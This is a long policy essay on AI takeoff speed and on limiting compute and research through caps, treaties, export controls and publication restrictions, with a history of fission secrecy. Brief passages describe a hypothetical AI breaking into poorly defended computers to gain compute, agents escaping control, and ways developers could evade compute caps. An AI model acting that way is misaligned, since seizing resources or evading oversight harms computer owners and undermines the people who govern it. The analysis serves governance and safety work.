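Several writers have made parts of this argument. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes Yudkowsky's early, half-joking law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The joke refers to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. As tools get cheaper and more powerful, people need less skill to do something dangerous with them, so more people could start a takeoff.

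Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), based on a talk with Carl Shulman, argues that the speed of a takeoff depends on whether hardware or software is ready last. If hardware is last, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, and they won't be able to run many more copies until they get more chips. If software is last, chips will have continued to improve, and the developers can run a great many copies immediately. Sandberg therefore suggested preparing for a late breakthrough by limiting the spread of AI and perhaps slowing Moore's law. He doubted that anyone would do it, because people have little incentive to maintain expensive protections against something that seems unlikely.

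*Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises his case against faster progress in hardware. More hardware brings AI sooner and lets developers build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. It creates a larger overhang and so a faster intelligence explosion, which leaves less time to respond and makes it harder to limit how much hardware the AI can reach. It also gives small projects a better chance of building AI, and Bostrom expected these to be less careful. One possible advantage is that a faster explosion is more likely to leave a single power in control, but he judged more hardware to be bad on balance.

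The same guide includes an objection from a reader, Kenzi Amodei, to Bostrom's view that computers were already good enough for most of the ways in which they help people communicate and make decisions. Amodei replied that people in the 1800s or the 1960s could have said the same about their own machines, and would have missed benefits that nobody could foresee. By limiting hardware, people could therefore lose much more than they expect, though this doesn't show that more hardware is safe.

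### How well the premises hold up

A takeoff begins with the techniques, data and chips already available, but AI that does research can invent techniques and generate data as it goes, so a shortage of either at the start may not last. Chips take longer to add because factories take years to build, but an AI might be able to reach many more chips than its developer owns. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers or rents more, and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that made its progress only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each improvement would then make the next ones easier. The speedup in this example depends on how many chips the AI can get, and therefore on computer security as well as the number of chips that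 exist.

More compute usually makes gains faster once a takeoff has begun. In the growth model with λ = 0.6, a hundred times as much compute makes research about 16 times as fast, if labour is the only other constraint. But Sandberg's argument also implies that extra chips don't always make takeoff more sudden, because the danger comes from accumulating one building block while another is missing. If chips are what AI developers are waiting for, having more of them brings human-level AI closer without leaving a large unused stock.

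By AI Impacts' reasoning, a new AI has less impact if capable models are already in wide use, because those models will have taken the easy opportunities, such as profitable investments or gaps in computer security. Removing those models could leave more for the new AI to exploit. Byrnes doubts that having them around would help much, because he thinks a sufficiently capable new AI could outbid or defeat all the weaker systems anyway. If the gap in capability is smaller than he expects, though, widespread AI could provide some protection.

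It is easier to show that plentiful resources let more people start a takeoff. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The estimate applies to things AI can already do, but people can also use cheap models and chips to find new methods.

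If each project had an independent 1% chance per year of finding the missing idea, ten projects would have about a 10% chance between them, and a hundred would have about 63%. In practice the chance would rise more slowly, because projects read the same papers and tend to try the same things. Sandberg similarly doubts that 10,000 researchers could do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten, since some experiments can't begin until others have finished. More projects also make it more likely that one of them is reckless, even if the discovery doesn't come much sooner.

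Whether anyone can limit the supply depends on the building block. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law*, an early essay on the subject, argued that chip production is so centralised that somebody could steer its progress. Chips also wear out, so the stock shrinks if nobody replaces them. A published technique or an open-weight model can stay in circulation indefinitely, so a government can at most restrict later ones.

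Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only when the limit affects something the jump needs. If Byrnes is right that ten H100s are enough to train a superintelligence, no plausible limit on compute would prevent it. But a country with 10,000 suitable chips could run far fewer copies of it than one with 10 million. If the new method resembles today's and requires large training runs, a shortage of chips could prevent the jump or make it smaller.

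### Stock and use, delay and speed

Reducing the stock of a building block is different from banning its use while the stock keeps growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, which together increase computing capacity about 3.75-fold a year. Suppose that today's chips could run just one copy of some future AI, and that the idea needed to build it arrives in five years. The table compares what happens if developers use the idea immediately and if a ban delays them another five years.

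| Growth in compute | AI first runs in | Copies at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 times a year | 5 years | about 740 |
| 3.75 times a year | 10 years, after a five-year ban on its use | about 550,000 |
| 1.5 times a year | 5 years | about 8 |
| 1.5 times a year | 10 years, after a five-year ban on its use | about 58 |

The ban alone delays the takeoff but gives it far more computing power. Limiting the growth of compute alone makes the takeoff start smaller without delaying it. Doing both delays it by five years and still leaves fewer than a tenth as many copies as doing nothing. Compute probably couldn't grow 3.75-fold a year for a whole decade, and a ban might make people buy fewer chips, so 550,000 is an extreme figure. But any growth in the stock of compute during a ban makes more available to the eventual takeoff.

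Delaying takeoff can be worthwhile even if it is no slower when it comes, because safety researchers would have more time to work and governments more time to prepare. Slowing the takeoff itself gives people time to study the actual systems and correct mistakes. A policy that achieves one of these aims may do nothing for the other, or even work against it.

Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. That follows if hardware keeps improving while everyone waits for the software. A lasting limit on chips would stop the hardware from improving, but techniques could still improve. If they still became three times as efficient every year, the same chips could do 243 times as much after five years. Some of those techniques might not work with the new kind of AI, but the rest would be an algorithmic overhang, ready to use as soon as someone found the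 missing idea.

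## Limiting computing power

Compute is the easiest building block to limit because chips are physical objects that people can count. Anyone can copy a technique or a trained model, and Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the leading open-weight models take up only about a terabyte of storage. But AI chips have to come from a factory, and a data centre with 100,000 of them is a large building that uses a lot of power.

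Few companies can make these chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that Nvidia designs most of them and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

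Governments can cap the size of training runs, make owners register their chips or move them to monitored sites, or control who may make and buy chips. These limits depend on each other. Nobody can enforce a cap without knowing where the chips are, and a register soon becomes incomplete if nobody tracks new chips.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues combine all three limits in a draft agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

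| Training compute | Rule | What it is meant to catch | Time to reach it with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval and monitoring | Medium-sized runs that might use new techniques | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | No larger post-training runs | Big upgrades to existing models | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No larger training runs of any kind | New models close to the 2025 frontier | 2 years |

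The times assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed.

The top limit is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model either, so Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin for error.

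The middle limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released many of them openly. Governments can't recall those models, but they could stop people from greatly improving them through post-training, meaning any training after the initial training.

The lowest limit is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Monitoring the runs above it would also show whether techniques were still improving despite the agreement. If they were, the coalition could lower all the limits.

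A separate rule would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Smaller clusters are exempt because they would need two years to reach the top limit, which is impractical. But by the same calculation, 16 unmonitored H100s could break the post-training limit in about ten weeks. This gap is more serious because the owner could start with a model that is already powerful.

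### How inspectors would check

Countries would have 120 days to find every covered cluster, list its chips in a register and bring it into a declared facility. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s from clues such as their size and power use. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Police could help by checking sales records and interviewing technicians, and the draft protects whistleblowers. But 1,000 hidden H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days, so the search has to find clusters that small, even though it may not succeed.

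New chips are easier to track. Inspectors would follow them from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Other factories could keep making them, so chips might pile up during the halt unless the coalition also used its power to limit annual output.

Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing. With current methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so connecting the chips with slow cables could prevent training but still let finished models run. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If these checks didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Monitoring built into the chips might eventually replace some inspections,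 but Scher and colleagues expect a version that could withstand a hostile government to take two to five years to develop.

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every run above 10²² FLOP. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave most decisions to a 15-member council voting by majority. The newer draft gives the United States and China vetoes, which may make it more acceptable to both, but either could also block a reduction in the limits. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower the limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days.

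### The 2023 compute cap

Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a simpler treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its top limit is also 10²⁴ FLOP, but regulation begins at 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's monitoring threshold. It has no separate limit for post-training and no fixed size above which clusters must be declared. Governments would report their own large concentrations of hardware and later negotiate over an international agency to check them.

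The 2023 proposal is stricter in one respect, because it bans people from having or using models above the cap as well as from developing them. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft gives GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the 2023 treaty would have taken GPT-4 out of use, while MIRI's draft would leave it available.

The two also count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers can train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and faster to process. Miotti's definition, read literally, would exclude operations on those numbers. MIRI's draft counts all operations in whatever format the developer uses, or converts them to 16-bit operations if that gives a higher total.

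Both proposals use the figure of 10²⁴, but a developer could do more with that much compute in 2025, when MIRI published its draft, than in 2023. If techniques became three times as efficient each year, the developer could do nine times as much.

### How a fixed cap weakens

The same process would continue under an agreement. Scher and colleagues use the rate of threefold a year, which comes from older estimates. After three years at that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, so a permitted run could produce a model the cap was meant to rule out. Ho's best guess is higher, at tenfold a year, and the range Barnett gives goes up to sixtyfold.

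| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the same FLOP buys after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times as much | 27 times as much |
| 10 times | 10 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
| 60 times | 60 times as much | 216,000 times as much |

These rates come from a period when training runs were growing quickly. If much of the progress depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a cap would also remove the gains from making runs larger, and the figure of 27 would be too high. MIRI's draft would slow progress further by restricting research. Nobody has observed the field with training runs held at a constant size, so it is hard to say how much slower progress would be.

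To keep a cap equally strict, governments would have to lower it and cover smaller clusters as techniques improved. At the threefold annual rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to 0.6 of an H100 after three years. MIRI says that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the limit would reach ordinary PCs in roughly three and a half to five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor PCs and think it would be wrong to try.

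A sudden improvement would give governments less time to respond. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress at a rate of threefold a year. Miotti's treaty would review the cap at least once a year, which might be too late after a discovery of that size.

Developers could also get around the limits without more efficient training by spreading a training run over many clusters that are each too small to need monitoring. MIRI's draft forbids this, but inspectors would have to notice that the clusters were working together. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though a skilled group might disguise it. Developers could also run a finished model for longer on each task, which can make it more capable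 without using any training compute.

### What less compute would do to the loop

In the growth model, the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to the power λ. With λ = 0.6, cutting a company's research compute to a tenth slows its research to about a quarter of its previous pace, so each doubling of efficiency takes about four times as long. The cut doesn't change the returns to research, r, because it affects neither λ nor β. The table uses the earlier example with β = 0.4, in which r is 1.5 if labour is the only input.

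| Months taken by | Labour is the only input, full compute | Labour is the only input, a tenth of the compute | Compute sets the pace, full compute | Compute sets the pace, a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6.0 | 24 | 6.0 | 24 |
| 10th doubling | 1.7 | 6.9 | 73 | 290 |
| All ten | 35 | 138 | 282 | about 1,120 |

If labour is the only input, progress still accelerates after the cut. The eleventh doubling takes six months, as long as the first would have taken with full compute. The company therefore takes about eleven and a half years to reach the pace at which it would have started without the cut.

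If compute determines the speed of progress, freezing it is enough to prevent acceleration. After a tenfold cut in compute, ten doublings take over 90 years. Which case is closer to the truth depends on σ, whose value researchers haven't settled.

The model counts the total compute a company uses for research but not the size of each training run, which is what a cap limits. A company with 100,000 H100s could divide them into 6,250 groups of 16 and complete 6,250 runs of 10²² FLOP in just over a week, none of them large enough to need approval. A cap on run size could therefore leave the company with at least as much compute for experiments as before. MIRI's draft relies on its separate research rules to stop the company from using those experiments to develop better general-purpose AI.

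A cap on training doesn't limit how many models a company can run to do AI research. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run, so a model that can do AI research could keep improving techniques without a large training run. Governments would then have to check what existing models are working on, which is much harder than detecting whether someone is training a new one.

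In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to be a pressing problem. METR later found that AI had probably helped Anthropic double its pace of progress, so that judgement now looks out of date. If governments adopted the draft now, checks on what models are doing would matter from the start.

### What export controls have done

US controls on chip exports to China are the closest thing to a large-scale test of chip limits. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips. These controls affect who gets the chips but do little to limit how many exist. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The controls therefore can't show whether a smaller world supply would slow a takeoff, but they show how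 well a government can keep track of chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, so China would have about 9% of the world total.

The estimate starts from court cases and press reports about nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had gone missing or that sellers had allegedly diverted. Epoch AI then guessed how much smuggling nobody had detected, and compared the result with evidence from dealers inside China. The two methods gave similar totals, about 530,000 and 700,000. The interval is so wide because authorities and journalists may have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of the diverted chips.

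Other estimates of China's total are somewhat higher because they include Western computing power that Chinese companies rent over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting the supply and about 2.8 million by adding up what Chinese AI companies seem to need. The analysts didn't share their numbers until both had finished, though the second analyst warned that both estimates could still be wrong.

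China's own factories can't yet make up for the restrictions. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to bring in the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap with the large US cloud companies. The controls have probably left China with much less compute than it would have bought without them, but it's hard to say how much less, partly because the Chinese government has itself restricted some imports.

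US policy has also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and it lifted the restriction in July. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with the United States taking 25% of the proceeds. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against such exports with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers.

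In November 2026 the government tightened the rules again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide Chinese companies with more compute than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule also extends licence requirements to chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US-owned buyers.

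The new rule closes a large gap, but it is far more permissive than MIRI's draft and has a different purpose. A cluster of 760 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 15 days.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows why the country rules matter. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Megaspeed acquired billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence because on paper it wasn't Chinese. Investigators still don't know how many of its chips went to China. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on December 3 he believed smuggling was happening, but said the company had followed the rules.

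Much of the difficulty in limiting computing power arises after chips are sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume governments can check who ends up using a chip, but include no technical means of doing so. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the October 2026 arrest of a Californian server dealer accused of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In this and similar cases, investigators had to piece together the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Trade statistics can also reveal smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

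Losing track of 3% of the world's compute would be a serious problem for a cap, even though it may not change the balance of power much. As Scher and colleagues argue, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If one in a thousand of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate stayed hidden, they would be equivalent to 660 H100s and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days.

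### Systems that need little compute

Even perfect tracking might miss the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects researchers to train on about ten H100s. A cluster of that size falls below the limit of 16 in MIRI's draft, so it could legally operate outside a monitored facility. In a year it could do about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of what the draft allows for a new model. The developer would have to report a run that was going to exceed 10²² FLOP, but inspectors could not easily discover an unreported one.

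Lowering the limits would help only up to a point. Scher and colleagues suggest that the cluster limit might have to fall to 8 H100s, which would cover Byrnes's ten H100s. But Byrnes also thinks a single gaming card could be enough. If a computer with one such card had a third of an H100's capacity, it would take about a year to reach even the 10²² threshold. A cap that covered this computer would also apply to a vast number of home computers.

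Both proposals also ban superintelligence itself, however little compute it needs. This would give governments a legal reason to stop a project that used little compute if a whistleblower or an intelligence agency told them about it, but measuring compute wouldn't help them find it. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not be robust if a very different and much cheaper way of building AI succeeded, which is one reason they also want to restrict research.

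Limits on chips could still matter after such a discovery. If governments knew where the large clusters were, they could shut them down or keep the new AI off them. They would have to act before the AI spread, and they still couldn't control the gaming cards in people's homes.

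## Restricting research and the publication of techniques

A cap on compute limits how many operations a developer can use, but better techniques keep raising what those operations can achieve. Scher (2026) therefore argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that an agreement to halt AI progress would have to restrict research as well as chips. Slowing research would keep a compute cap effective for longer, and limiting chips would make new techniques harder to test.

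Much AI research uses too little compute for a cap to restrict it. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large models from 2024. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in about a day and a half. MIRI's draft agreement would start monitoring only at ten times that number of operations.

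Developers can withhold their results, governments can control exports of know-how, and an international agreement could ban the research itself. Withholding and export controls keep a technique from others, but whoever has it can keep using and improving it. These two measures might slow the leading developer a little, since even the leader borrows ideas from rivals' papers, but only a ban would slow it directly.

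### What developers keep to themselves

AI companies used to publish many of their most important results. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. This was changing by 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training data, training compute and training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

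Academics at Stanford and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from new criteria and newly included companies, and the index covers much more than techniques. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have published far more detail. Scher thinks that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have to rely on what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind.

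Withholding research information can also deprive the public of evidence about AI progress. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said other developers could use this information to speed up their own work.

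METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it to check. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that could stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders would most like to see that analysis, because disagreement over compute bottlenecks accounts for much of the disagreement over takeoff speed.

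Companies don't always place such limits on outside researchers in exchange for access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk of AI agents escaping control inside their companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apart from exceptions marked in the report, none of them redacted anything important to its conclusions. Evidence about how agents might misbehave probably reveals less about how to build better ones.

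Brinsa writes that Anthropic had also been more open about the speed-up in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one. METR could compare the two only because Anthropic had shared the private version.

In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish business, refused on December 4. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity may be a reason not to publish the material, but that a company can still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

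Byrne has a good point, because a company can share a secret with some people and still keep it from its competitors. Each additional reader does make a leak more likely, and parliamentary committees have little practice in guarding technical secrets. A specialised agency might be a safer recipient. But White's letter also mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A government could hardly enforce such a limit without seeing the kind of evidence Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for getting any report at all, but thinks Congress should demand the full version.

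### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with permission or not at all. Twenty-three involve AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must name the recipient, the intended use and the expected price.

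China has proposed adding AI and other technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said one aim was to prevent loss of control and improper diffusion, and that the revision wasn't directed at any particular country (金融界, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). The revision would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies outright, including AI that generates malicious code.

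The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also does not cover access to models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The exemption for public technology is sensible, because no licence can recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. It also means the controls don't affect the main way AI techniques have spread.

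They could still affect what Chinese developers publish next. The ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that a new release containing a listed technique might need a licence. AsiaOne also reports that in July the authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

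The draft doesn't restrict research within China. A company there could discover a listed technique, use it on all its chips and let its AI develop it further. Export controls of this kind might reduce the number of countries where a fast takeoff could begin, but they wouldn't slow one that began in China. They are also harder to enforce than controls on chips, because an engineer can memorize a technique and take it across a border without leaving the shipping records that a smuggled server would.

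### MIRI's list of restricted research

*Article VIII* of MIRI's earlier draft treaty goes much further. It names five categories of research that governments would have to restrict.

The broadest category is any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. This research raises software efficiency in the growth model, so restricting it acts directly on the feedback loop. Read literally, the category covers new network designs and better training data. It also covers a program that halves the electricity a chatbot uses, because the same saving lets a fixed stock of chips run twice as many AI researchers.

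Another category is meant to protect the limits on chips. It covers ways of spreading a training run across many places, and training methods designed for consumer hardware. If someone worked out how to train a large model on thousands of home computers, inspectors watching every data centre could still miss the training run.

The treaty would also restrict research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. This might not cover the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, because it is a learning algorithm and so arguably counts as machine learning. It also isn't an improvement to the methods behind today's frontier models, so a determined lawyer could argue that it fits neither category. An annotation to the draft acknowledges a similar problem with AlphaGo, which doesn't fit neatly into the stages by which developers now build language models.

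The remaining two categories are better ways of manufacturing AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient ones. Restricting these would stop new generations of chips from becoming more powerful, although factories could keep making existing designs.

A research division of the treaty's international agency would sort all of this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research, which they prevent. Nobody could fund, supervise, teach or publish banned research, so a university lecture on it could break the treaty. The division could also change the categories as circumstances changed, for example to cover a new kind of learning algorithm, provided officials heard about it in time.

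How much the treaty restricts would therefore depend largely on these officials. Critics have suggested clearer tests, such as requiring researchers to declare a specific task, or banning any system that works well when moved to a different field. Both tests would restrict some harmless work and miss some dangerous work. In their newer draft, Scher and colleagues aim to keep the restrictions as narrow as possible. The draft protects specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and would cover other paradigms only if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

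American law already restricts some ideas. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The government can also order inventors not to publish their patent applications, and has issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. But the courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed much of the same information.

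### Finding forbidden research

*Article IX* of the same draft would have each country create or empower an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish people who break them. The agency would also give researchers a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident. International officials could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and monitor where former frontier AI staff live and work. According to an annotation, countries might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

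How practical these restrictions are depends on how many people would have to be watched. Scher and colleagues give estimates from a few thousand, if only technical staff at leading companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer does. They consider tens of thousands reasonable. Fewer people could lead such work. David Luan, who ran Amazon's research lab for general AI, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget.

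Larger secret projects are also more likely to be exposed. If each member has an independent 2% chance per year of reporting the project, one with 100 people has an 87% chance of exposure within a year, and one with ten people has an 18% chance. Scher considers whistleblowers one of the best ways to find covert projects and suggests paying them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers people who report financial offences 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

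Scher's paper lists 28 possible measures and considers three kinds of people who might break the rules.

| Who might break a research ban | How inspectors could find them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A secret government project | Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Good security, possibly with an undeclared data centre |
| A known AI company | Auditors, automated review of its code, checks on what its models are working on | Proving that the checks cover everything |
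| Academics and small groups | Their own publications, tip-offs, records of chip rentals | Small experiments leave few traces |

Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. But researchers usually can't tell from a small experiment whether an idea will work in a large model, and larger tests are easier to detect. A hidden group might therefore accumulate promising ideas without knowing which ones would work at scale.

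The group would also need a large cluster to benefit from its discoveries, so inspectors could review the code of every training run on monitored chips and look for unapproved methods. This would stop a small hidden laboratory from using the world's big data centres, even if nobody found the laboratory. It wouldn't help if the group had a large secret data centre of its own, which Scher regards as the hardest problem for the whole scheme.

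Other checks are weaker. Inspectors could test finished models for gains in ability that the declared research can't explain, but developers can't predict abilities well enough to tell which gains are unexplained, and models are getting better at recognising tests. An agreement could also give inspectors the right to search suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such searches and doesn't let countries refuse them, but no country has ever requested one.

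Even if some people broke it, a ban could make a compute cap last much longer, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that the total effort going into frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. In the growth model with λ = 0.6 and labour as the only input, a tenth of the workforce makes progress at about a quarter of the old pace, and a hundredth at about a sixteenth. If techniques had been becoming three times as efficient each year, they would then improve by about 32% a year with a tenth of the workforce, or 7% with a hundredth. The compute needed for a given model would halve every two and a half years or every ten years, respectively, compared with under eight months before the ban.

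All of this assumes that people do the research. Once AI can do it, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any staff who might reveal it. Copies of a model are easy to make and hard to find, especially if the model is small enough for consumer hardware. Inspectors could scan the inputs and outputs of models on monitored chips for signs of forbidden research, and this would raise fewer legal objections than surveillance of human scientists. But running a model takes few chips, so nearly all chips would need monitoring, and users might disguise their requests.

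Scher therefore suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of training data and capping scores on tests of research ability. Given METR's findings at Anthropic, this precaution seems to come late for the leading companies' models. Governments could still try to keep these models from spreading, but Scher doubts that the companies' security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

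### What happened when physicists kept fission quiet

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. The physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, realised that if each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris not to publish any measurements of these neutrons, and researchers at Columbia University briefly held back their own.

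Joliot answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because a related American result had already reached the press. On April 22 his group reported in *Nature* that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Two days later, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a powerful new explosive. A first official meeting on uranium took place in Berlin before the end of the month.

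The second attempt, after war had broken out in Europe, went better. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to delay publication if the work seemed sensitive, and scientists mostly agreed. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton suggested that the common form of uranium could be turned into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also split. His paper and the first papers on plutonium's discovery did not appear until 1946.

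Secrecy probably did some good in one case. The Columbia group found that very pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor, and kept the measurement secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The German project then depended on heavy water, which was scarce. A published American figure would have exposed the mistake. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected impurities, and the cost of purifying graphite was another reason not to use it.

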